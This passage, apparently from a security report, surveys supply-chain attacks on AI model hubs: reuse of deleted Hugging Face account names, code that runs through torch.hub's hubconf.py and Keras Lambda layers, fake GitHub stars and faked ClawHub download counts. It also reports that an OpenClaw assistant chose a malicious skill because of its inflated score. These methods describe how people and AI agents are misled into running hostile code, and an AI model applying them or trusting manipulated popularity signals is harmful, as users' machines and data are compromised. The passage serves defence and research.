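In the attacks described so far, a careful reader could have spotted a difference between the false address and the genuine one. But if the owner of a well-known account deletes it, an attacker may be able to use the original address. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face made the names of deleted accounts available to anyone.

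Suppose a company called DentalAI, an invented example from their report, publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images. Clinics and software makers build the address DentalAI/toothfAIry into their programs. DentalAI later deletes its account. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model to a new repository called toothfAIry. Every program that still contains the address now loads the attacker's files.

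The danger is harder to notice if DentalAI has moved its models to another account before deleting its own, perhaps because a larger company has bought it. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so that nobody's programs break. The redirect keeps working after the deletion, but it stops as soon as someone registers the old account and recreates the model's name:

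| | The owner deletes the account | The owner moves the models, then deletes the account |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at the old address | Nothing is there, and requests fail | Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address |
| What users notice | Their programs stop working | Nothing |
| What happens once an attacker has recreated the address | Programs work again, with the attacker's model | Programs switch from the real model to the attacker's |

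A user whose program fails has a reason to investigate and may replace the address before an attacker gets to it. When a repository has been moved, users get no such warning at any stage. This mostly affects organisations that merge or change their names. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, people with the right permissions can move a repository from one organisation to another, but cannot transfer one directly between two individual users.

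An edit-distance check can't catch this attack, because the new address is identical to the old one. A recreated repository starts with no downloads or likes, and a screenshot of the one that Saraf and Balassiano made shows no likes. The attacker doesn't need to fake them, because the programs that load the repository were set up with its address long ago and don't check likes.

### Which platforms were affected, and how they responded

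Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on Google's computers. A green tick marked the models that Google had confirmed would run there. Several models with ticks belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered the name of one of these accounts and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they ran the model from Google's catalogue, they gained access to its container, which had only limited rights within Google's cloud.

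The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, where it gave the researchers the permissions of the service running the model. They considered this an initial foothold in a customer's Azure account. They later removed the malicious code used in both tests from Hugging Face. They also found vulnerable entries on Kaggle, Google's data science site, which offers thousands of Hugging Face models, but did not describe an attack there.

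The customers in these examples might never have visited Hugging Face. They would have trusted Google or Microsoft, whose catalogues supplied whatever was at the old address. The green tick was in effect attached to the model's name, so it remained when the files under that name changed.

Next, the researchers searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for projects that load models from Hugging Face, then extracted the model addresses and checked whether each account still existed. They report "thousands of susceptible repositories", including some well-known ones, but give no exact number and no names. Some of the addresses were default settings, so users would load those models without choosing them. It is also unclear how many of the projects are still used. The researchers, who sell protection against this weakness, present evidence that it is widespread but do not mention any criminals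 who had exploited it.

They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches its catalogue every day for models whose accounts have disappeared, marks them as "verification unsuccessful" and prevents customers from running them. This should stop most attacks through Vertex AI, but it may miss a deleted account that someone registers again before the next daily search.

SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* confirms that Microsoft and Hugging Face also received warnings, but describes no change by either. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed. Among other measures, they advised users to request one exact version of a model instead of the latest. A program that does this should fail if it reaches a recreated repository, because the attacker's files don't include that version.

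Hugging Face could also stop letting people reuse old names. GitHub already does this for some container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. According to GitHub's *username reference*, if the owner of a public image with more than 5,000 downloads renames their account, GitHub permanently retires the image's old name. A similar rule for models would protect the most popular addresses, and honest newcomers would lose only a few names. It would not protect less popular models, though, and a hospital or factory may depend on one of them.

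## PyTorch Hub and TensorFlow Hub

Unlike Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub rather than storing them itself, so the popularity signal its users are most likely to see is a repository's GitHub star count. TensorFlow Hub no longer has its own site, because Google moved its models to Kaggle in 2023. The malicious models described so far were all on Hugging Face, though some of the attackers also used ModelScope or Ollama. But models from PyTorch Hub and TensorFlow Hub can also run code on a user's machine, and every load from PyTorch Hub does so.

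### From a GitHub name to hubconf.py

PyTorch Hub is the name of both a catalogue on the PyTorch website and a group of loading functions called torch.hub. To add a model to the catalogue, a publisher submits only a description page, which the maintainers can accept or refuse. According to PyTorch's instructions for publishers, an accepted page appears on the website within 24 hours. The publisher has to find a host for the weights and keeps the code in their own GitHub repository, so they can change the code after the page is accepted without asking the maintainers.

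PyTorch Hub's loading functions work with any public GitHub repository that contains a file named hubconf.py, whether or not the repository is in the catalogue. PyTorch's official guide, *torch.hub* (2025), describes hubconf.py as an ordinary Python file with one function for each model on offer.

Suppose a developer wants ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition model, from the repository pytorch/vision. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub*, a copy of the program from 2025, contains these steps:

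1. The program splits the name into an owner, pytorch, and a repository, vision. If the developer hasn't asked for a particular version, it takes the repository's main branch.

2. It checks whether the user trusts the repository.

3. It looks for a copy in the cache. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 6.

4. It asks GitHub for a list of the repository's versions, to make sure that the requested one doesn't come from somebody else's copy of the project.

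5. It downloads the whole repository as a ZIP file and unpacks it.

6. Python imports hubconf.py, which runs whatever instructions the file contains outside its functions.

7. The program calls the function named resnet50. This builds the model and usually downloads the weights.

The publisher's code runs in steps 6 and 7 with the user's privileges, so an attacker wouldn't need a malicious pickle or a flaw in a library. The weights are a further risk because, by default, PyTorch's function for downloading them doesn't compare the file with a known hash and opens pickles without the restricted mode. This matters mainly when the publisher is honest but someone has tampered with the weights, since a dishonest publisher can already run any code through hubconf.py.

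Two other functions in torch.hub let a developer list a repository's models and read their help texts. Both have to import hubconf.py, so a developer who uses them to read about a model before loading it still runs the publisher's code.

PyTorch Hub's cache gives existing users some protection. Hugging Face's software checks for a newer version each time it loads a model, but torch.hub keeps using its cached copy until the user asks for a new one. If an attacker took over a popular repository, the malicious code would reach new users and newly installed servers first.

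### The trust_repo setting

Few models on Hugging Face need custom code, so a request to switch on trust_remote_code can be a warning sign, as it was for the fake Qwen2 models. On PyTorch Hub every model comes with code. The equivalent setting, trust_repo, can therefore only establish whether the user trusts the publisher. It has had four possible values:

| Value of trust_repo | What happens when the user loads a model |
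|---|---|
| True | The code runs without a question, and the repository joins the user's trusted list |
| False | The program always asks for confirmation |
| "check" (default since version 2.11) | The program asks for confirmation unless it already trusts the repository |
| None (default before version 2.11, now removed) | The program prints a warning if it doesn't trust the repository, then runs the code anyway |

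PyTorch's developers added the setting in version 1.12. The note accompanying the new setting, *torch.hub security improvement*, explains that torch.hub had until then assumed that users trusted whatever they loaded. The developers chose the mildest default, None, and older documentation said it would change to "check" in version 2.0. That change came eleven releases later, in version 2.11, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 23 March. According to the release notes, earlier versions ran code from untrusted repositories "with only a warning".

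The confirmation question shows the repository's owner and name, and pressing Enter counts as a refusal. This gives a developer who has copied a misspelt address one chance to notice it. But in the 2025 program, "check" skips the question for repositories from four GitHub accounts, PyTorch's own and three that belong to Meta, the company where PyTorch began. It also skips the question for anything the user has already downloaded, which the developers chose "to minimize friction" when they introduced the setting. Someone who loaded a malicious repository under the old default might therefore never be asked about it.

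A user's consent also applies to the repository's name rather than to a specific version of its code, so if the publisher later adds malware, the program can download the new version without asking again. On an automated test server, nobody is there to answer the prompt, so the easiest solution is to set trust_repo to True in advance.

The question includes nothing about the repository's quality or popularity. An unsure developer would probably open the repository's GitHub page, which shows its star count.

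### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users star a repository to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, and some users star each other's projects in exchange. GitHub's rules forbid both. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched for such stars in the public record of all GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars.

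The program StarScout looked for two patterns. One was an account that had starred a single repository and done almost nothing else. The other, called lockstep, was a group of accounts that kept starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout reported a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories if each repository had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A seller can give fake accounts realistic names and pictures but still has to deliver the stars on time, which makes lockstep difficult to avoid.

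StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories were innocent, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, making up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up over 10% of the repository's total stars. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

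Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested StarScout in two indirect ways. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) in a malware campaign that another team had already exposed. They also found that 90% of the 18,617 repositories StarScout flagged had since disappeared, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. These differences are good evidence that StarScout mostly found improper activity, though not that every star it counted was fake.

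It is less certain how many of the repositories contained malware. He and colleagues conclude that most of the fake stars promoted short-lived phishing repositories, which trick people into running malware. They could not examine the deleted repositories because the public record doesn't include files, so they relied on similar repositories that were still online and on the deleted ones' names, which often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Some of the deleted repositories may have broken copyright rules instead, and owners may have deleted others themselves.

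He and colleagues could read the files in the 1,783 repositories that remained. In a random sample of 299 of these, 93 (31%) were spam or phishing. This is the study's best direct measurement, but it includes advertising spam as well as malware, and it describes the repositories that had survived longest. Another 45 of the 299 were AI projects, many of them research code or start-up products.

One malicious repository had 111 stars, of which StarScout flagged at least 109 as suspected fakes. The repository posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency when run. A visitor, presumably a victim, had posted a warning in the discussion on its page.

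He and colleagues reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all were offline by August 2025. They had also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still available. They suspect that GitHub deletes fake accounts without always examining what those accounts promoted, which would mean it is missing an easy way to find malware.

Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the records of GitHub's trending page. The true number is probably higher, since the records cover just five programming languages, though these include Python. He and colleagues credit GitHub's ranking with filtering out most of the fakes, which would make it harder to manipulate than Hugging Face's list was in May 2026. But many of the repositories may have been too small to reach the page under any formula, because they averaged only about 205 suspected fake stars each.

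Fake stars also attracted few real ones. A repository that gained 1% more fake stars gained on average 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for the same increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and a careless owner might both buy stars and neglect the project. The findings give an honest start-up a reason not to buy stars, but they would hardly discourage a criminal, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

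An attacker who wanted to reach PyTorch Hub's users could buy stars from the same sellers and add a hubconf.py file to the repository. He et al. did not report how many of the 18,617 repositories had such a file, and it is probably too late to check the ones that have been deleted.

### How TensorFlow Hub became part of Kaggle

Google first connected TensorFlow Hub to Kaggle in March 2023, when it let Kaggle users attach the hub's models to their code notebooks (TensorFlow, 2023). Since 15 November 2023, links to the old site, tfhub.dev, have led to Kaggle Models. When TensorFlow announced the move, it told developers that they didn't have to change their programs because the loading library would fetch copies of the models from Kaggle. A program written in 2020 may therefore now get its model from a different site without its owner noticing.

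Kaggle reports that more than 2,300 TensorFlow models are available from the old hub. TensorFlow has since archived the code repository for tfhub.dev, so nobody can add to it.

As long as Google controls both sites, a stranger can't take over an old TensorFlow Hub address the way they could take over a deleted Hugging Face account. This protection doesn't cover the Hugging Face models in Kaggle's catalogue, and Saraf and Balassiano found that some of those were vulnerable.

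Kaggle did not let everyone publish models at first. Applicants had to email the Kaggle team their username, the organisation name they wanted and a link to a profile picture. Kaggle didn't ask in its announcement for proof that applicants belonged to the organisation, though the team may have requested it later. Even a short manual check would have made it harder to create dozens of accounts than it is on Hugging Face. Kaggle now invites users to learn how to share models, but doesn't say in the invitation what checks a new publisher has to pass.

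The announcement promised community comments and "improved model usage statistics". It did not define those statistics, so it does not show whether Kaggle counts downloads the same way as Hugging Face, or whether repeated requests from one server would raise the count.

### What a TensorFlow model can execute

Many TensorFlow models come in a format called SavedModel, a folder that contains the weights and a graph, which is a plan of the operations that turn the model's input into its output. Most of these operations are arithmetic, but according to an older version of TensorFlow's security policy, TensorFlow can also read and write files, use the network and start other programs while it runs a graph. An attacker could add operations that do this to a working model without any Python code.

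TensorFlow's developers warn in their current security policy, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They advise people to run such models only in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

A SavedModel can also contain Python code through Keras, a library for building neural networks out of ready-made layers. Keras's Lambda layer lets an author add a Python function to the network. It is meant for small calculations, such as squaring every number that passes through, but the function can just as easily collect passwords. JFrog explains that Keras stores the function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python, in a settings file inside the SavedModel.

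An attack through a Lambda layer can begin as soon as Keras loads the model, but other attacks begin later. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300*, an entry in the company's list of model threats, describes SavedModels with operations that are not part of standard TensorFlow. These operations run only when someone uses the model to process data, so a test that only loads the model would miss any harm they do. A model with such an operation may also be harmless, and the company's scanner flags it only as a possible risk.

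Keras 2.13 introduced a safe mode that by default refuses to load Lambda layers. But the CERT Coordination Center points out that the check covers only the newest Keras file format, not the older SavedModel and H5 formats. A developer with up-to-date software can therefore still load an old-format model with no check on its Lambda layers. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* also describes a way around the safe mode itself.

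TensorFlow's developers treat a flaw as a security problem only if it affects people who use the software as recommended. Running an untrusted model outside a sandbox isn't recommended use, so they would not regard a SavedModel that steals files as evidence of a flaw in TensorFlow. This leaves users to protect themselves, though many probably think of a model as data. The developers also acknowledge in their security policy that there are "no good ways" to detect malicious models.

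### Custom code on five platforms

The finding that 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories have custom code comes from a comparison by Siddiq and colleagues, who also studied PyTorch Hub, ModelScope, OpenCSG (another general model hub) and OpenMMLab (a small collection of models for analysing images). They did not include TensorFlow Hub or Kaggle.

They collected 128,487 Python files from the repositories with custom code and traced which of them could run while a model was loading. This left 67,009 files, which they searched for weaknesses with several programs. The table shows the results from Bandit and from a similar tool, Semgrep, which here found more of the serious problems, such as unsafe pickle loading:

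| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Of these, flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep | Main safeguard, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | Automatic scans of uploads |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | Warning after download |
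| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | trust_repo |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | Maintainers review every submission |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that PyTorch Hub is particularly exposed to attacks that run code on a user's machine. The percentages are high, but they represent only 12 repositories for Bandit and 10 for Semgrep. Many of the warnings concerned code that runs system commands, opens pickle files or executes text as a program. Such code is dangerous if an attacker can control its input, but its presence doesn't mean the author intended harm.

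The team also compared the files with more than 7,600 signatures, many of them for known malware. Three PyTorch Hub repositories matched, all on rules that detect references to virtual machines. The infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines to avoid researchers, but harmless software may refer to them too. Siddiq and colleagues did not regard the matches as clear evidence of malware on any of the five platforms.

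They write that anyone can upload models to PyTorch Hub, which is true of models its loading functions can fetch but not of those in its catalogue. They also list the confirmation question as a safeguard, but in October 2025 PyTorch Hub only printed a warning by default.

### Less abuse, less use or less scrutiny?

The best documented attacks on people who download models all took place on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear malware on PyTorch Hub, but they examined only the 26 repositories in its catalogue, not everything torch.hub can load. Their study provides no evidence either way about Kaggle, and they did not investigate inflated star or download counts on any platform.

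*Less use* is part of the explanation, at least for new models. Siddiq and colleagues found that nobody had created a PyTorch Hub repository between October 2022 and September 2025, while Hugging Face gained thousands of repositories with custom code in some months. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter and the uncensored GGUF models exploited interest in recent releases, and a catalogue without new models attracts few people looking for one. However, old programs may still load models through torch.hub every day, and the size of the catalogue doesn't indicate how many do.

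There may also be *less abuse*, because PyTorch Hub offers an attacker little that GitHub doesn't. The catalogue's maintainers can refuse a submission, and a fake model outside the catalogue would have to attract visitors through GitHub or a link from elsewhere. The attacker could ask those visitors to run a script instead. TensorFlow's formats don't seem to deter attackers, since JFrog found malicious TensorFlow files on Hugging Face in 2024, though far fewer than PyTorch ones.

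*Less scrutiny* is harder to rule out. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on PyTorch Hub, whereas Hugging Face scans every upload and outside researchers regularly examine the whole site. Their search for developers' discussions of trust_remote_code and trust_repo returned 23 results from PyTorch Hub's forums, none of them relevant, and 39 relevant results from Hugging Face. People might also count a malicious repository with a hubconf.py as GitHub malware without connecting it to PyTorch Hub.

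Low interest from attackers seems the most likely explanation for PyTorch Hub, because the same effort would reach more people on Hugging Face or on GitHub itself. This is a judgement about motives, but scanning public GitHub repositories for malicious hubconf.py files would test it directly. There is too little evidence to choose between the explanations for Kaggle. It has thousands of models and a community that comments on them, so an attacker would have more reason to target it than PyTorch Hub's catalogue of 26 models.

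## Whether developers rely on popularity when they choose a model

Security companies often claim that a high download count makes developers trust a malicious model. Popularity can help an attacker by making a repository easier to find, since people sort by downloads or browse the trending list. It can also reassure someone deciding whether to run the repository's code. Developers say they pay attention to popularity, but no published study seems to have measured how much a download count affects which AI model they choose.

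### What developers say

In their 2023 study of model reuse, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users. They invited the people who had published the most models, and the 12 who took part had each published between 4 and 2,500. These users therefore knew the hub much better than someone downloading their first model.

Most of them first decided whether an existing model could do the job, then picked out some candidates on a hub, downloaded a few to test on their own task, and put the best one into their product. Popularity mattered mainly when they picked the candidates. Almost all of them called it important, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that it was more helpful than signs of quality or maintenance. One engineer said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good starting point. A technical lead thought that popular models were usually well maintained.

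Popularity helped the participants decide which models to try, and they tested those models before using them. Testing should expose a model that works badly, but it doesn't protect against malicious code that runs as soon as the model loads, so an attacker only needs to get a malicious model among the few that a developer tries.

Only three of the 12 mentioned security or privacy risks. Ten complained about missing information, which may be one reason they relied on popularity. The ninth most downloaded model on the hub at the time had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

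The interviewers asked directly whether popularity was helpful, which probably made participants more likely to say it was. Most participants also preferred models from companies such as Google and Meta. Those models tend to have high download counts, so it is hard to tell whether the company's name or the number mattered more. Developers may rely on popularity more now that the hub has about 50 times as many models, but newer interviews would be needed to confirm this.

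Researchers use download counts as a shortcut too. *HugSelect* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing models, notes that existing selection methods typically rely on popularity, tags, model cards, benchmark results or criteria set by hand. To test a similar tool, *PTMPicker* (2025) started with 543,949 Hugging Face models and kept the 5,069 that had a model card and at least 2,000 downloads in the past month, in order to include only "well-maintained and widely adopted" models.

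### How users read security labels

There is better evidence that security labels affect trust. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues surveyed 62 people for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. They didn't reveal that the survey was about security. Participants read short programs that load a model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel using each program.

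Two of the programs differed only in whether Keras's safe mode was on. Another two differed in whether PyTorch's restricted mode, a setting called weights_only, was on:

| | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras safe_mode: average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Keras safe_mode: worried that the model could run code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights_only: average comfort | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| PyTorch weights_only: worried that the model could run code | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

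The same people rated both versions, so the setting very likely caused the difference in their answers, though seeing the versions side by side may have exaggerated it. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the name "safe_mode" is reassuring, whereas "weights_only" describes what the program loads. But participants also knew that the PyTorch setting required them to get the model's code separately, which may have worried some of them.

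Participants were right to feel somewhat safer with either setting, because both block common attacks. But they trusted safe mode more than it deserves. Digregorio and colleagues found several new ways to run code on a user's machine while safe mode was on. Half of the eight participants who still worried about this were security specialists.

Of the 53 participants, 39 (74%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face. Yet when the researchers uploaded their own attack files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, it labelled two of them "Safe". Both files were in skops, a format for sharing simpler machine-learning models. None of the site's scanners supported skops, but a user who saw the label would have had no way of knowing that.

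The survey measured self-reported comfort rather than behavior. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts, so the percentages may not apply to all developers. They didn't ask about download counts, likes or the "Verified" badge. The findings support the claim that security labels create trust, sometimes too much, but they don't show that popularity does.

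### Flagged models in public code

What developers do is easier to study in their code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, then looked for the models in software packages, in apps on Hugging Face and among the models that other people had trained further:

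| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 GitHub repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models trained further by others | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Apps on Hugging Face (Spaces) | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

A flagged model may be harmless, so these figures don't mean that 5,040 projects contain malware. The flagged model with the most mentions, in 976 places, is a tiny model from Hugging Face that developers mostly use in automatic software tests. In Digregorio and colleagues' tests, Hugging Face labelled Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing.

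Nguyen and colleagues usually call the models "vulnerable", which is a better description than "confirmed malicious artifacts", the phrase they use in one sentence. They don't report that any of the models harmed a user. They also acknowledge that a program can contain a model's name without loading the model.

To see how developers use flagged models, they examined 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub repositories, leaving out test files. They turned each file into a graph, a map of how the model's name travels through the program, and searched for shapes that recurred. Developers used the name in four main ways:

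- They passed it straight to a loading function.
- They stored it in a variable and loaded the model later.
- They passed it through a function of their own.
- They loaded the model only under some condition, for example if the program had no saved copy.

None of the recurring patterns had the program check who had published the model or compare the file with a known hash. The conditions in these patterns only controlled which model to load or when.

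This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in code, but not that they never happen. The search returned only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library, so it could have missed a precaution that few developers take. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs to make them easier to compare, so they probably would have missed a developer who requested an exact version of a model, which is normally specified as text. A developer may also have studied the publisher's page before writing any code, which would not show up in the program.

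Nguyen and colleagues next looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. They found 554, and 553 of them met their conditions for unsafe loading. But they counted a program as unsafe if it didn't mention the relevant protection, even though current versions of PyTorch and Keras switch theirs on by default, so the real share is probably lower on up-to-date machines. Developers had switched on trust_remote_code in 48 places, which is more telling because they have to do that deliberately.

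### A sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads

Apart from test models, the flagged model that Nguyen and colleagues found most often in GitHub repositories was a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text sounds positive or negative. It came from an account named lxyuan and had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 594 places across 449 repositories. The scanner flagged it because its weights were available as a pickle file.

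Other people had also trained 24 new models from the classifier, only four of which had moved to safetensors, and 82 apps on Hugging Face used the classifier. One of the GitHub projects, an office automation tool called activepieces, has a Hugging Face plugin that refers to the classifier, and the project publishes ready-to-run packages that include the plugin. Someone who installs such a package may use the classifier without comparing it with other models or seeing its download count.

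These numbers don't show whether developers ignored the warning because the model was popular. They may have chosen it for another reason, such as its support for several languages, or copied its name from a tutorial. Their programs would then have produced many of the downloads. If the imaginary company with ten test servers used this classifier, it would add 9,000 downloads in 30 days, so 73 such companies could produce all 655,000 in a month. The developers may also have added the model before the scanner flagged it.

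A high download count can therefore result from developers' choices as well as influence them. Researchers could learn a little more by comparing the date each project added the classifier with the classifier's download count at the time. But even if most projects added it after it became popular, its quality might explain both its popularity and their choice. Nguyen and colleagues recommend surveying developers about why they use flagged models.

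### Fake download counts on ClawHub

Two demonstrations on ClawHub come closer to testing the effect of fake popularity. ClawHub is a registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. In January 2026, when the assistant was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill named "What Would Elon Do" that was supposed to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked.

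O'Reilly exploited a flaw in the registry to raise the skill's download count above 4,000. He reported that 16 developers in seven countries ran it within eight hours, and he then ended the experiment. He told the news site The Stack that users see a high download count and "assume popularity equals safety".

The demonstration proved that someone could fake a download count on ClawHub and that real developers would run a stranger's skill. It is also a rare case in which a fake count can be compared with the number of people affected. The skill had about 250 recorded downloads for each developer who ran it. But the demonstration doesn't show that the fake count persuaded any of them. The assistant was attracting enormous attention that week, and the skill's joke name might have made people want to try it anyway. O'Reilly had no control group, such as an equally appealing skill published at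 the same time with its true download count. Without one, we can't tell how many developers would have run the skill if its count had been real.

Two months later, the security company Silverfort repeated the idea on a larger scale. *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars that secretly sent the user's name and network domain to the company. Silverfort used a different flaw to add more than 20,000 fake downloads, and the skill rose to first place in its category. In six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities.

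The 3,900 figure is a count of runs, not people. An assistant might use an email skill many times a day, and 65 assistants using it ten times a day would reach that total in six days. Silverfort, which offers a tool for checking skills, also had no control group. It writes that users began to find the skill after the count went up, but doesn't say how long the skill had been available before then or whether anyone had used it.

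ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so the fake count may have worked by making the skill more visible, even if no one cared about the number. Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw assistant to find an email and calendar skill. The assistant picked the malicious one because it had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads and partly on how well the skill's description matched the request. This was a single reported trial, but it suggests that fake popularity can influence software as well as people.

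### Two randomised experiments

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, did use control groups, but they studied ordinary Python packages instead of AI models. They ran both experiments in 2023.

In the first experiment, they chose 100 of 622 new packages at random and had acquaintances add stars to the packages' GitHub pages. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. By the end, the median package with only acquaintances' stars had 19 more stars than the control group, and the median package with both kinds had 69 more. Over the next few months, neither group gained detectably more downloads than the control group.

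In the second experiment, the researchers used a script to download 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times each and compared them with 19,102 others. They again found no sign that the extra downloads attracted real ones.

This is the best evidence against the claim that fake popularity works, but it has limited bearing on attacks like the fake Privacy Filter. Shen and Sood kept their numbers small to avoid misleading people. They added 100 downloads to each package, while the fake Privacy Filter had 244,000. They also avoided pushing any package onto a trending list, so they tested whether popularity reassures people but not whether it helps them find a package. The download experiment may not have tested reassurance well either, because PyPI's download records go into a public database that a developer choosing a package might never open.

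The experiments could also have missed real effects. When Shen and Sood compared average downloads in the second experiment, they could reliably detect only an increase of about 83% or more, because a few packages with huge download counts distorted the averages. Their comparison of medians was much more precise, but a median would hardly move if the fake downloads had a large effect on only a few packages. Such an effect could still help an attacker, who may need only one victim at the right company.

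Shen and Sood contrast their results with earlier experiments in which popularity clearly mattered. In an artificial music market, showing people how often others had downloaded each song made the leading songs more successful. On a social news site, fake positive votes led to more positive votes, but not for posts about information technology. Shen and Sood suggest that technically skilled people may judge quality for themselves, especially when a bad choice could break their software. This is plausible for a package a developer plans to rely on for years, but seems less likely for a model somebody wants to try for five minutes.

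### When popularity is a reasonable signal

It is reasonable for a developer to consider genuine popularity when choosing a model. Nobody can inspect three million models, and if thousands of people have used one for years, they have had many more chances to notice malicious behavior. Popular models also tend to have better documentation. In *Learning From the Best*, the most popular 10% of the models studied had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub than the least popular 80%. Good documentation may attract users, or publishers may write more once a model has users.

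Popularity is a less reliable guide to how well a model works. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested sentiment classifiers and found that a German one ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by score on one of the tests. A model can become popular because it came out early, is easy to install or is the default in other software.

A minimum download count would have protected developers from some of the attacks on Hugging Face, but not from attackers who made their models look popular. *PTMPicker* excluded models with fewer than 2,000 monthly downloads. A developer who did the same would have rejected lqc_model, with 108 downloads, and Mir2k's more popular model, with 1,488. They would still have accepted the fake Privacy Filter and probably qwen2-tiny.

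*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of how to choose language models, recommends looking at likes, trends and benchmark results as well as downloads, which automated systems can inflate. This is sensible advice for judging quality, but checking several popularity signals is safer than checking one only if an attacker can't fake them together. The fake Privacy Filter had fake likes and ranked first on the trending list.

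### How to measure the effect

Shen and Sood propose showing developers made-up packages that differ in their stars, downloads and documentation. The same method would work for models. Researchers could fill a copy of a model hub with harmless models and ask developers to choose one for a realistic task, such as sorting customer reviews. As in Digregorio and colleagues' survey, participants wouldn't learn that the study was about security until afterwards.

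In the simplest version, each participant would see two equally good models with similar descriptions. Separate coin tosses would decide which model showed 200,000 downloads instead of 200 and which came first on the page. If the download count had no effect, about half of the participants would choose the model with more downloads. With 400 participants, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so 65% would be clear evidence of an effect, but 52% would not. Comparing how often participants chose the model in each position would show how much of an advantage comes from being easy to see.

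An attacker needs people to run a model's code as well as choose the model, so the researchers should also measure whether people run it. They could give each participant a single model whose page asks them to run a setup script, showing a randomly chosen half a high download count and the rest a low one. Everything would run on an isolated practice machine. If 20% ran the script with a low count and 30% with a high one, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another two groups could receive a model that needs no script. If popularity matters more when an attack depends on a person's consent, the download count should make a bigger difference in the groups asked to run a script.

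People may take more risks on a practice machine than on their own. Hugging Face could avoid this problem, without faking anything, by hiding the download counts of real models from a random half of its visitors for a few weeks. If visitors who couldn't see the counts spread their downloads over more models, the counts must influence which models people choose. In a separate test, the company could change only the default order of the list. AI coding agents now choose and install software with little supervision, so researchers could also give them the choice tasks thousands of times, varying only the download count.

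## What Hugging Face scans, flags and removes

Hugging Face automatically scans files in both obscure and popular repositories and shows security labels beside them. A developer who distrusts download counts can check these labels. But a file can be online before its scan finishes, and a bad result triggers a warning without blocking the file.

### From upload to label

When someone uploads model files to Hugging Face, such as weights in a pickle file or a Python setup script, the site records the change as a commit. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a scan by ClamAV, a free antivirus program that mainly looks for patterns from known malware. Each scanned file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. If any file is unsafe, a message warns visitors to the repository.

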